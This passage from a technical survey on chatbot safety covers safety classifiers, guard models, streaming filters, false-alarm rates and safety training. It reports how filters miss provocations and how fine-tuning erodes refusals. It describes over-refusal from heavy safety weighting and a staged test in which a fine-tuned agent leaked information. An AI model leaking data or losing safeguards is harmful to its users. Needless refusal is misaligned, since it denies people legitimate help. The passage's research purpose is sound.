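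The topic filter looks for politics, religion, drugs, medical advice, and sex or dating, whether or not anyone says anything offensive. Xu and colleagues trained it on Reddit forums devoted to those subjects. On its own it removed many of the milder unsafe replies but hardly any of the worst, which went from 22 contexts to 21. It is more useful for subjects that a classifier for insults ignores. When the researchers had people hold conversations about the sensitive topics, their safety classifier flagged only 9.6% of the examples. The topic filter recognised 71% of those about medical advice and 80% of those about drugs. It is therefore more likely than the safety classifier to catch someone asking how much they can drink after taking an opioid, though it would still miss a fair number of such questions.

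Judges preferred plain BlenderBot to the version with only the topic filter 63% of the time. That was the only filtered version whose score differed reliably from an even split. It changed the subject in 8.0% of ordinary replies, which may explain the result, but the version that also had the new classifier changed the subject just as often and split the judges evenly. Xu and colleagues say they aren't clear why. The preference for plain BlenderBot may be partly chance. Even so, at a rate of 8.0%, about 57% of ten-reply conversations would contain at least one pointless change of subject.

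A filter also requires the operator to load two models instead of one, and anyone who receives the chatbot's weights can leave the filter out. This is partly why the researchers tried to train safe behaviour into the chatbot itself.

### Filters trained on another system's mistakes

Researchers usually grade a classifier with the F1 score for the unsafe class:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

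Precision is the share of flagged messages that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe messages that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100 on both.

The classifier trained on provocation dialogues scored 80.8 on messages from such dialogues, while the best classifier without that training scored 61.5. The two kinds of classifier scored within a few points of each other on three older test sets of Wikipedia comments and offensive sentences written by people. One classifier without the extra training scored 95.1 on a standard set of offensive messages but 60.7 on the provoked bots' messages. It had learned to recognize the insults people write to each other, but many of the bots' messages were agreeable replies to vile messages.

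To test whether the advantage came from seeing whole conversations, Xu and colleagues also trained a version that read one message at a time. It scored 78.3, so context added 2.5 points and most of the gain came from the provoked examples. The test conversations involved the same kinds of bot and the same kind of paid provocateur as the training conversations, which favored these classifiers. The gap would probably narrow on a chatbot that behaves differently.

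A pipeline behaves very differently from BlenderBot, as Siri's alarm and Woebot's encouragement showed. BlenderBot's conversations contain few polite sentences that are dangerous because the system misunderstood a request. A developer building a filter for a pipeline should therefore collect that pipeline's own failures, including the logged intent and action, and train the filter on them.

Such examples are scarce. Khatri and colleagues (2018) addressed the same shortage for open-domain chatbots in *Detecting Offensive Content in Open-domain Conversations using Two Stage Semi-supervision*. The "two stage" in the title refers to how they supervise the training, not to checking a message and then a reply. According to Xu and colleagues, the work uses weaker kinds of annotation to label more data than people could by hand, which helps adapt general toxicity classifiers to conversation.

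In a related method, Xu and colleagues used their best classifier at that point to label a large quantity of Reddit posts and chatbot training conversations, then trained a new classifier on the human and machine labels together. With this filter, BlenderBot gave acceptable replies in 151 of the 180 contexts, against 157 with the classifier trained on human labels alone, a difference well within chance. The new filter changed the subject less often in ordinary chat. Machine labelling may therefore reduce false alarms, but it can't easily train a classifier to catch mistakes that the labelling classifier misses. A few hundred real failures from the pipeline would probably improve the classifier more than a million machine-labelled posts.

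### Language models as filters

Xu and colleagues' classifiers apply one fixed definition of what is unsafe. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a language model, so a developer can state the rules in words. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to read a prompt with four parts: a numbered list of forbidden categories with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user or the chatbot, the conversation, and the required answer format. The model writes "safe" or "unsafe", then the numbers of any categories that the message violates. The probability of that first word serves as a score, so the developer can choose how strict the filter should be.

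The separate instruction for each speaker matters because a harmless question can get a harmful answer. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo, so the filter should pass the question but flag the answer.

Inan and colleagues altered some of the training examples so that Llama Guard would follow the list of rules in its prompt. If a message violated the rule on weapons, for example, they sometimes deleted that rule and changed the correct answer to "safe". A developer moving Llama Guard from a chatbot to a pharmacy's booking system could therefore rewrite the list rather than train a new classifier. The researchers report some success with new policies in this way.

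Under one of the original rules, any reply to someone who expresses an intention to harm themselves is unsafe unless it points them to health resources, even if it is entirely supportive. This rule would have been useful for Woebot, but only 89 of the 13,997 labelled user messages concerned suicide or self-harm, so the model had few examples from which to learn it.

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a later family of filters with a third label, "controversial". To find examples for it, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues split their training data in half and trained a strict and a lenient classifier on one half. Both classifiers then labelled the other half, and the examples they disagreed on became "controversial". An operator can treat that label as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

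The choice of mode has a large effect on the filter's scores. On user messages from the public Aegis test set, the 8-billion-parameter filter scored an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation set, loose mode did better, scoring 81.3 against 68.8 for strict. The people who built these test sets disagree about how much to forbid, and a filter that follows one set of rules will score poorly under another. Similarly, a filter set up for a restaurant-booking pipeline could be a poor fit for an adult chatbot.

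This also affects the headline results. Zhao and colleagues report an average F1 of 90.0 on English user messages, compared with 87.0 for PolyGuard, the best earlier filter, but their average uses whichever mode did better on each test. With either mode used throughout, the average is about 86, slightly below PolyGuard's. An operator who has labelled some of their own conversations can use them to choose the right mode, but one who installs the filter untested can't count on getting 90.0. On replies, the filter leads without switching modes. Strict mode alone averages 83.6, compared with 79.9 for the best rival, 70.7 for Llama Guard 3 and 67.5 for Llama Guard 4.

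### Judging a reply while the model writes it

Step 3 of the two-stage algorithm assumes that the reply is finished. Current chatbots usually show text as they generate it, so the operator must either hold back the whole reply until it has been checked or risk showing something unsafe. Several newer filters therefore check partial replies.

This is mainly a concern for systems built on large language models. A template appears all at once, and a neural generation component in a booking pipeline writes a sentence or two, so checking the whole reply takes little time.

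The streaming version of Qwen3Guard gives a verdict after every token, a word or part of a word. It needs training examples that mark where a reply becomes unsafe, which people find hard to agree on, so Zhao and colleagues marked them automatically. They cut an unsafe reply off at each token in turn and had several language models continue it. They marked the reply as unsafe from the first token where at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and another model also judged the text so far unsafe. In use, the filter intervenes only after two suspicious tokens in a row, because single verdicts are unsteady.

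The filter's F1 scores are about two points lower than those of the version that reads whole replies. In 86% of 813 unsafe replies, its first flag was in the sentence that human annotators had marked as the first unsafe one. When the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, detection was harder, and the filter caught about 67% of cases within the first 128 tokens.

StreamGuard, from Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, estimates where a reply is heading. For each partial reply in its training data, language models write $M$ continuations, and a judge gives each completed reply a harm score between 0 and 1. The target is their average:

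$$\hat{v}_t = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} O\left(x,\; y_{\le t} + c_m\right)$$

Here $x$ is the user's message, $y_{\le t}$ the reply up to token $t$, $c_m$ one continuation and $O$ the judge. A reply that begins "To build a bomb, first you must" gets a high score because most of its likely continuations contain instructions, even though the reply itself contains none yet.

On the same 813 unsafe replies, StreamGuard intervened by the end of the first unsafe sentence in 92.6% of cases and missed 4.9%, compared with 89.9% and 7.9% for the streaming Qwen3Guard of the same size. This test contains no harmless replies, so it can't measure false alarms. On a separate set of harmless replies chosen because they resemble dangerous ones, StreamGuard flagged 4.5% and Qwen3Guard 4.6%. StreamGuard's improvement therefore doesn't seem to come from flagging replies more readily.

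The filter's forecasts depend on which model wrote the continuations it was trained on. Kavumba and colleagues also trained versions on continuations from a single model, and the filter was on time in 93.8% of cases when that model was a Llama model and 85.9% when it was a Qwen model. If a developer moves such a filter to a chatbot that responds very differently, it may forecast replies the new chatbot would never write.

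*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) filters a reply after each sentence. A buffer holds the sentence until the filter has checked the reply up to that point, so the user sees only sentences that have passed. The language model writes the next sentence during the check. Yu and colleagues report that SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe replies within two sentences and flagged 7.41% of harmless replies at some point.

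One of their five test sets was their own, built in the same way as SentGuard's training data. The following averages use the other four:

| Filter | Unsafe replies caught within two sentences | Harmless replies flagged at some point |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 73% | 13.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 65% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3Guard, whole-reply version | 84% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3Guard, streaming version | 78% | 8.5% |
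| SentGuard | 91% | 8.1% |

SentGuard still does best when the test that favors it is left out. That test also shows how badly a filter can perform on text unlike what it was trained for. Llama Guard 3, which was trained for finished messages, flagged 59% of the harmless replies, many of which included a model's written-out reasoning. Half-finished reasoning about a dangerous question looks much like the start of a dangerous answer.

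The streaming filters that Kavumba and colleagues timed took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision. Even the slowest took slightly less time than an 8-billion-parameter chatbot takes to write its next token. Yu and colleagues replayed replies averaging 160 tokens in 16 short pieces, with a 36-millisecond check for each piece. Pausing the chatbot for every check would add 576 milliseconds to the reply. Running the checks while the chatbot wrote added 36 milliseconds at ordinary speeds, because only the last check ran after the writing had finished. These simulations measure the delay at the end of the reply, but the first words also arrive later because the buffer must fill first. At 20 tokens a second, a ten-token opening takes half a second to write.

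A streaming filter also needs a way to handle the half-written reply when it flags a problem. Zhao and colleagues tested CARE, a method that holds back up to 40 tokens, deletes recent text when the filter flags a problem and has the model try again, up to five times. On prompts designed to defeat its safety training, a small Qwen model's share of safe replies rose from 47.5% to 85.7% as rated by one judge model, and from 64.7% to 95.7% as rated by another. Users waited for an average of 70 extra tokens, which may be acceptable if they get an answer instead of a change of subject.

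### The price of false alarms

Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, separate three quantities that a filter affects. Residual risk is the probability that the filter lets a harmful reply through. Utility loss is how much less useful the replies become. Usability loss covers the harmless replies that the filter rejects and the delay it adds. They hypothesize that any attempt to reduce residual risk must worsen one of the other two.

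Researchers at Enkrypt AI tested commercial filters from Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and others, along with general language models used as filters. The tests included attacks and harmless requests about subjects such as medicine and law that superficially resemble harmful ones. The researchers conclude that stronger security often makes a system less usable. Enkrypt AI sells one of the filters tested, so this general pattern is more persuasive than any ranking of products. The researchers also note that language-model filters are typically five to ten times slower than classifiers.

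The hypothesis is true of a single classifier with an adjustable threshold, since lowering the threshold flags more messages, both safe and unsafe. It is less convincing for improvements in general. When Xu and colleagues trained their classifier on conversations with provoked bots, BlenderBot gave fewer unsafe replies and also changed the subject less often. Better training data can reduce both problems, whereas adding more checks usually can't.

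Suppose a pipeline has five checks, one each on the message, the intent, the action, the wording and the text inserted into it. Each wrongly stops 1% of harmless turns, and their errors are independent. The share of harmless turns that at least one check stops is

$$1 - 0.99^5 \approx 4.9\%$$

and the share of harmless ten-turn conversations with at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39\%$$

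These rates are realistic. BlenderBot with the provocation-trained classifier and the topic filter changed the subject in 4.8% of ordinary replies. If all five checks made the same mistakes, they would stop only 1% of turns and affect about 10% of conversations, but four of them would be redundant. Checks that catch different faults also tend to raise different false alarms.

Most of the replies the checks stopped would be harmless. In friendly chat, a classifier judged 1.8% of plain BlenderBot's replies unsafe. Suppose a system with that rate has five checks that together catch 90% of its unsafe replies. In 1,000 turns, they would stop about 16 unsafe replies and 48 harmless ones. To keep false alarms to 1% of turns overall, each check could wrongly stop only about 0.2% of turns.

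False alarms also add up within a single reply when a streaming filter checks it repeatedly. If SentGuard checks a reply 16 times and its errors are independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per check would flag 7.7% of harmless replies, close to the 7.41% that Yu and colleagues measured. Their harmless replies came largely from tests about dangerous subjects, so ordinary conversation should trigger fewer false alarms.

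A pipeline developer can make false alarms less disruptive by giving each checkpoint a different response. If the intent is doubtful, the system can ask a question such as "Do you want me to set an alarm, or are you asking about your medication?", which delays a user with a harmless request by a few seconds. If an action is doubtful, the system can wait for confirmation. Only the final reply check has to replace the whole answer, and if the system uses pre-written replies, the developer can remove that check from every template that contains no inserted text. Those turns then go through four checks, which lowers their false-alarm rate from 4.9% to 3.9% with almost no loss of protection.

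## Training the model to reply safely

A safety filter does not make the model itself less likely to write something unsafe. Developers can also try to change the model, so that nobody can remove the protection by leaving out a component. The simplest methods work on the training data. A developer who finds an unsafe example can delete it, replace its reply with a better one, or keep it as an example of what not to write.

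### One bad example under three methods

A chatbot learns by raising the probability of the recorded reply to each message in its training data. Xu and colleagues give an example in which someone writes "Holy f*ck he's ugly" and gets the reply "So are you!" This pair teaches the model to answer one insult with another. The table shows what each method does with this exchange, including a 2023 recipe in the last row.

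| Method | What the model learns from |
|---|---|
| None | The insult, with "So are you!" as the wanted reply |
| Cleaning | Nothing, because the developer deletes the pair |
| Baked-in safety | The insult, with an offer to talk about paddleboarding as the wanted reply |
| Wanted and unwanted replies | The insult, with a change of subject as the wanted reply and "So are you!" as an unwanted one; also a harmless question about someone's cats, with the change of subject as an unwanted reply |

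### Removing unsafe examples

Xu and colleagues tested two ways of cleaning the Reddit discussions used for training. They used models of 400 million parameters because larger ones cost too much to train repeatedly from scratch. Example-level cleaning deletes an exchange if a classifier flags either the reply or the messages before it. Author-level cleaning deletes everything by anyone who had more than 12% of their posts flagged. They then gave each model new Reddit contexts and counted how often a classifier flagged its replies.

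Without cleaning, the classifier flagged 15.9% of replies. Example-level cleaning reduced this to 5.8% and author-level cleaning to 11.1%. Xu and colleagues suggest that many people who are usually polite sometimes write offensive posts, which author-level cleaning keeps. Author-level cleaning also left only 30% of the original data, compared with 70% for example-level cleaning. Neither method made the replies less similar to human ones, measured by word overlap.

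These gains apply to ordinary Reddit discussions, and a cleaned model can still respond badly to a hostile user. Example-level cleaning deletes hostile messages even when someone answered them well, so the training data has no examples of a good answer to abuse. When a user's message contains a slur, the model defaults to copying the user's words and agreeing with them.

DialoGPT, another chatbot trained on Reddit, shows both. Its developers had removed offensive forums from its training data, yet when a user said old people were gross, it answered, "They are gross." It gave acceptable replies to 52.8% of the 180 provocations, or 61.7% when the researchers made it write longer replies. A model trained on Reddit without that cleaning gave acceptable replies to 57.2%. The models differ in other ways, but these results don't suggest that cleaning helped against provocation. People are also often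 hostile to chatbots. Xu and colleagues cite a study in which people swore almost 30 times as much at a chatbot as at another person.

Removing obviously harmful examples from the training data can fail to prevent harmful behavior in newer systems. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on invented records of an agent using tools, then testing whether it would leak information in a staged scenario. The leaking rate rose from 4.6% to about 24%, and filtering the training records made no meaningful difference. A model may therefore learn harmful tendencies from examples that each look harmless.

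### Replacing the reply

Baked-in safety keeps hostile messages in the training data but changes the replies to them. Xu and colleagues ran a classifier over the data, and wherever it flagged the last message or the reply, they replaced the reply with a fixed apology or a non sequitur. They then trained the model in the usual way. Developers need the classifier only to prepare the data, not to run the model.

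With further training of this kind, the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot gave acceptable replies to 75.6% of the provocations, up from 55.0%. Using the same classifier as a filter raised this to 87.2%. $R$, the relative reduction in unsafe replies, was 46% for training and 72% for filtering. Filtering produced acceptable replies to 21 more provocations than training did, a difference of nearly three standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. The number of provocations that drew the worst replies fell from 22 to 14 with training and to 6 with the filter. When the classifier was trained partly on machine-labelled data, the gap between filtering and training was only ten provocations, which could be chance.

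A filter probably does better because it checks the sentence the model has written, while the trained model has to predict from the conversation alone whether its answer will be unsafe. The model's training data also contains some misleading examples. If someone gave a rude answer to "How was your weekend?", the researchers' procedure replaced that answer with a non sequitur, which taught the model to change the subject after a friendly question.

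Xu and colleagues also tried including non sequiturs from the start of training. That model changed the subject in 97.2% of Reddit contexts but only 0.4% of friendly chats, and it gave acceptable replies to 68.3% of the provocations. It may have learned to recognise Reddit's writing style rather than hostility. The provocations came from chatbot conversations, which look more like the friendly chats.

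### How the safety weight produces over-refusal

The developer has to decide how often the model sees the replaced examples compared with ordinary conversation. Xu and colleagues set this with a weight. Raising it made their model safer on Reddit contexts, but also made it deflect far more of them:

| Safety weight | Fixed apology: replies that deflect | Fixed apology: replies flagged as unsafe | Non sequitur: replies that deflect | Non sequitur: replies flagged as unsafe |
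|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17.1% | 4.5% | 0.2% | 7.5% |
| 0.3 | 50.4% | 1.8% | 12.6% | 5.6% |
| 0.5 | 57.0% | 1.4% | 29.3% | 3.3% |
| 1.0 | 83.4% | 0.4% | 49.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.5 | – | – | 66.1% | 0.9% |

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a kind of message $x$ makes up a share $q_{\text{safe}}(x)$ of the replaced examples and $q_{\text{ord}}(x)$ of the ordinary ones. If ordinary conversation has a weight of 1 and the safety examples a weight of $w$, a model that fits this mixture well will have

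$$\frac{P(\text{deflect} \mid x)}{P(\text{ordinary reply} \mid x)} = w \cdot \frac{q_{\text{safe}}(x)}{q_{\text{ord}}(x)}$$

Suppose grumbling about a neighbour makes up one in 1,000 replaced examples and four in 1,000 ordinary ones. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 increases the model's probability of deflecting such a message from about 2% to 20%, although the message is no more dangerous.

The model may then deflect much more than 20% of the time. BlenderBot uses beam search, which looks for the complete reply with the highest probability. A fixed apology gets the full 20%, while thousands of differently worded ordinary replies share the other 80%, so the apology can easily be the most probable single reply. Non sequiturs name varying topics, so they also split their share. This would explain why the apology became the dominant reply at much lower weights than non sequiturs did.

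For the human tests, Xu and colleagues chose a weight of 0.3 for the apology and 1.5 for the non sequitur. Judges preferred plain BlenderBot to the apologising version 60% of the time. The non sequitur version did not differ reliably from plain BlenderBot, and it almost never changed the subject in friendly conversations with people. But it deflected two thirds of Reddit contexts, while example-level cleaning had removed only about 30% of Reddit exchanges. If those shares are comparable, at least half of its deflections were unnecessary by the classifier's standard. A developer who measured over-refusal only in friendly chat would have missed this.

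### Training on unwanted replies: BlenderBot 3x

Meta put a later chatbot, BlenderBot 3, online in 2022 and collected conversations from users who agreed to share them. The chatbot had a safety filter, but judges still found 0.6% of its messages inappropriate in ordinary conversations and 2.4% in conversations with hostile users. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) used these conversations to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x, and to revise baked-in safety.

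They started by varying the canned reply. Software picked out something the user had mentioned, such as football, and put it into one of several templates, producing replies like "Talking about football in this context seems to be a sensitive subject." They did this to help the model connect the deflection with the message that prompted it.

They also taught the model when not to deflect, by pairing harmless messages with the canned reply and marking it as unwanted. For unwanted replies they used a method called the Cringe loss. At each token of the reply, the model's score for that token is $s^-$. Training draws an alternative from the tokens the model already considers likely, with score $s^*$, and tries to reduce

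$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*} + e^{s^-}}$$

The loss falls as the alternative's score rises above the unwanted token's, so training makes the model less likely to write the canned reply after a harmless message.

Before training the full model, Xu and colleagues compared versions with 3 billion parameters. They used a reward model, trained mostly on human ratings, to estimate how many replies were good. They also measured the replies' word overlap with replies written by experts, where higher is better.

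| Training | Replies rated good | Word overlap | Safe replies, ordinary users | Safe replies, most hostile users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BlenderBot 3 | 83.3% | 16.52 | 98.2% | 64.2% |
| Good and bad replies from user data | 90.4% | 17.48 | 97.8% | 59.8% |
| The same, with unsafe replies marked as unwanted | 71.3% | 12.27 | 98.0% | 64.8% |
| The same, with one canned reply as wanted | 39.7% | 13.82 | 100% | 99.4% |
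| The same, with varied canned replies as wanted | 87.7% | 15.59 | 100% | 99.4% |
| Varied canned replies, wanted or unwanted by context | 90.4% | 17.18 | 100% | 99.6% |
| The last recipe, plus unsafe replies marked as unwanted | 88.8% | 17.35 | 100% | 99.8% |

Marking unsafe replies as unwanted did little by itself. The model often became incoherent, probably because it was trained on what to avoid but not on what to say instead. Using one canned reply made the model almost perfectly safe but ruined its conversation. Varying the reply repaired most of the damage, and the harmless counterexamples nearly restored both quality scores to their levels before safety training.

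The safety figures are probably too high. The classifier that judged the replies had also chosen the unsafe training examples, and it was almost certain to accept a canned reply. The reward model had also labelled training data. Word overlap is a more independent measure, and its recovery from 13.82 to 17.18 suggests that the revised recipe reduced over-refusal, although nobody counted needless deflections directly.

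In human evaluations of the full 175-billion-parameter BlenderBot 3x, inappropriate replies in harmless contexts fell from 1.3% to 0.4%. That model learned from both good and bad replies, but its description doesn't mention the canned-reply pairs, so the result supports training on unwanted replies in general more than it supports this particular method.

### Preference training and partial answers

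*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) notes that companies don't fully disclose how they train their assistants, and lists reinforcement learning from human feedback among the common methods. Like other preference training, this method uses wanted and unwanted replies, but it compares two replies to the same message.

Direct preference optimisation does this without a separate reinforcement learning stage. For a message $x$ with a preferred reply $y^+$ and a rejected reply $y^-$, it reduces

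$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \left[\log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the model it started from, $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a setting that controls how far $\pi$ may move from $\pi_0$. Training reduces the loss by making the preferred reply more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was under $\pi_0$.

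The choice of preference pairs determines whether this training produces a useful assistant or an evasive one. Suppose a user says they have taken OxyContin and asks how much they can drink. A developer could rank a flat refusal above "Two beers should be fine." They could also rank a partial answer above the refusal, such as a warning that alcohol and opioids together can stop a person's breathing, with advice not to drink and to call a pharmacist. The model then learns to withhold only the dangerous part of an answer.

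In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) automated this choice with a method called NEST. The model writes several replies. One scoring model rates each reply for helpfulness, $r$, and another for harm, $c$. A reply is safe if $c$ is negative. Among the safe replies, NEST chooses the one with the lowest $r \times c$. For example, it chooses an explanation with $r = 2$ and $c = -3$ (product −6) over a curt refusal with $r = 0.2$ and $c = -4$ (product −0.8), even though the refusal is slightly safer.

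Zhang and colleagues avoid stock refusals because they think models learn them too superficially. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to 1,000 harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information". In a training experiment, a model learned a fixed refusal about as quickly as an unrelated fixed sentence, within roughly 100 steps. The two also produced similar gradients, 59 and 54, compared with 7 for natural replies written for each request. This suggests that the model was largely memorising a sentence. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison can't show whether length, relevance or familiar wording explains the difference.

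Training a model on stock refusals can also make it refuse harmless questions. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, argue that a model learns to associate refusing with every recurring feature of the harmful examples, including harmless features. If most training requests containing the word "kill" are refused, the model may also refuse a question about killing weeds. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) found this tendency early in the fine-tuning of a small Qwen model. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that adding too many safety examples made models reject harmless queries, and a high safety weight had a similar effect on BlenderBot.

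The wording of the refusal also seems to matter. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates the statement of refusal in a training reply from the reason for it, and concludes that the statement contributes significantly to false refusals. A developer could therefore keep the reason in training replies and drop the statement.

### What training can change in a pipeline

Safety training cannot change a generation component that uses templates, so a developer has to edit the sentences by hand. The other components can learn, but each learns something different.

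Cleaning an understanding component's training data would usually be a mistake, because a component trained without examples of abuse or mentions of drugs will struggle to recognise either. The developer can apply the equivalent of baked-in safety by correcting the labels. For example, if the data labels "I've taken OxyContin, how many drinks can I have tonight?" as an alarm request, the developer changes the label to medical risk. To avoid false alarms, the developer should also add similar but harmless messages, such as "I've taken my vitamins, set an alarm for ten". These serve the same purpose as the unwanted canned replies in BlenderBot 3x.

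The developer can also change how sure the component must be before it treats a message as dangerous. If a missed danger costs $C_m$ and a false alarm costs $C_f$, it should raise the alarm when the probability of danger exceeds

$$\frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, this threshold is about 2%. Unlike the safety weight in BlenderBot's training, the threshold can be adjusted later without retraining anything, provided the component's probabilities are reasonably accurate.

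A learned dialogue policy is trained with rewards. Suppose it earns 20 points for completing a request and none for handing the user to a person, and loses 100 for an unsafe action. It scores best by acting whenever the risk that the action is unsafe is below about 17%. If the developer raises the penalty to 2,000 points, that limit falls to about 1%, and the policy will hand many harmless requests to a person. Changing the rewards cannot make the policy account for a painkiller that the understanding component failed to record.

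A neural generation component has weights, so every method in this section can apply to it. But if its only input is an action such as "decline, topic: insult", training can improve only the wording of the refusal. The component can't learn to detect contempt in the user's message because it never receives that message. Where the component also receives the conversation, as in SimpleTOD, safety training can have much the same effect as in an end-to-end model.

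### Whether safety survives later fine-tuning

A developer who needs one of these components today may start with a language model that another company has already made safe, then fine-tune it for a single job, but fine-tuning may undo the earlier safety training. In a 2020 study, Xu and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter model with non sequiturs from the start, and a classifier flagged only 0.05% of its replies to Reddit contexts. After they fine-tuned the model on friendly, inoffensive conversations, the classifier flagged 13.2%. Models trained on cleaned data, which had done worse than this model before fine-tuning, ended at 6.4% and 6.8% after the same fine-tuning.

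Fine-tuning on data unrelated to safety can still make modern models less safe. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on two general question-and-answer datasets with no safety-related content. They tested 150 saved versions on 440 unsafe requests. Training on the human-written answers increased harmful compliance in every case.

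The increase varied by chance. Two Llama models trained with the same data and settings, but different random seeds, complied with 73% and 82% of the requests, a difference of about 40 requests. A developer who tests only one fine-tuned model could easily conclude that a safeguard worked when the result was due to chance.

Fraser and colleagues also had the Llama model write its own answers to the training questions and then trained it on those. It lost much less of its safety, so the damage seems to come more from unfamiliar content or formats than from fine-tuning itself. Earlier work that they cite found lists and mathematical formats especially harmful. Training a pipeline's state tracker could therefore weaken its safety, because it has to write lists of slots and values, but this is a guess. There seem to be no studies of safety-tuned models retrained as intent classifiers or state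 trackers, and the nearest evidence comes from role-playing chatbots and agents.

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct to play 95 characters, training a separate model for each. They tested the models on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. The original model refused 98.5% of them, and the role-playing versions refused 74.8% on average. Refusal rates fell more for villains than for other characters. The researchers then trained three models on the same ten roles and averaged their refusal rates over three tests. The size of the drop depended on the base model. Llama fell from 95.1% to 73.0%, Qwen2.5-7B from 94.3% to 81.3%, and Gemma-2-9B from 98.1% to 91.4%.

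Agents are a closer match to a dialogue policy because they choose actions. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, trained three models on harmless demonstrations of using websites, then gave them both ordinary and harmful tasks:

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2% → 22% | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% |
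| GLM-4-9B | 5% → 17% | 27% → 54% | 3% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% → 7% | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% |

Hahm and colleagues describe a consistent loss of safety, but only Llama refused less often after fine-tuning. GLM and Qwen had refused very few of these tasks before fine-tuning, and probably completed few of them because they were bad at using websites. Fine-tuning made them more capable of doing harm but no less likely to refuse. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 63 tasks. If so, Qwen's increase in refusals amounts to six tasks.

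The results for writing and running code are clearer. Refusals fell in all five models tested, from 15% to 3% in Llama and from 20% to 3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash, though only from 40% to 37% in GPT-4o-mini. A developer who turns a language model into a dialogue policy should expect it to refuse less often and should measure refusals separately from completed harmful tasks.

Fine-tuning can also make a model less accurate in ways that refusal tests don't detect. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher rewrote the replies in 1,617 conversations to sound warmer and fine-tuned five models on them, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o. The warm models refused AdvBench requests about as often as the originals. But their error rate on questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories was 7.4 percentage points higher on average, and 11 points higher when the user stated a false belief. Two models trained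 on colder versions of the same replies showed no comparable loss, so the warmth seems to be responsible. The same could happen in a pipeline if someone fine-tunes the generation component to sound friendly and that component also decides which facts to include.

Training a model to explain its refusals may help safety last, but it clearly slowed the loss of safety in only one of three comparisons. After further ordinary training, models that Zhang and colleagues had trained on fixed refusals gave harmful answers to between 75% and 87% of AdvBench requests, compared with 59% to 70% for models trained on NEST's explanations. However, the NEST models had started out safer. The harmful rate rose by 30 points with NEST and 26 with fixed refusals on Qwen, by 60 and 63 points on Mistral, and by 26 and 38 points in the third comparison.

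Xu and colleagues made replies safer by mixing safety examples into the later training. When they gave non sequiturs triple weight during fine-tuning, the classifier flagged 0.2% of replies instead of 13.2%. Mixing in safety examples did little for the role-playing models, raising the average refusal rate from 73.0% to 76.7% for Llama but lowering it from 91.4% to 87.8% for Gemma.

Zhao and colleagues did better by looking for risky examples in the role-play data. They compared how likely the original model was to give each training reply under two prompts, one describing the character and one that also told the model to be unsafe. If the second prompt made the reply more likely, they counted the example as risky. On those examples, training penalised the model for moving away from its original probabilities. This kept refusals at 87.1% for Llama, 92.0% for Qwen and 95.2% for Gemma, with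 about the same skill at role-play.

A developer may still be able to repair the model after fine-tuning is finished. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes finding the direction in the original model's activations that is associated with refusing, then building it into the weights of the fine-tuned model. This requires the weights of both models, so a developer who fine-tunes a model through another company's interface can't use it.

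## Controlling wording at generation time

Controllable generation acts while the model writes each reply, so a developer can usually adjust it without retraining, unlike safety fine-tuning. Early methods made language models noticeably more polite on ordinary text, but control tokens had little effect when people tried to provoke the chatbot. All of these methods have less to control in a pipeline system, because the dialogue policy has already chosen what the reply will convey.

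### Control tokens and styles

Xu and colleagues defined their "safe" control token using a classifier's labels on the training replies. They made tokens for styles of speech, such as calm, formal and cruel, in the same way.

They tested the tokens on 400-million-parameter models trained on Reddit discussions. A separate classifier then judged the replies to new Reddit contexts:

| Token | Replies flagged as unsafe |
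|---|---|
| None | 16.1% |
| Safe | 6.1% |
| Calm | 3.8% |
| Cheerful | 4.9% |
| Formal | 6.7% |
| Relaxed | 13.0% |
| Unsafe | 74.4% |
| Hostile | 81.4% |

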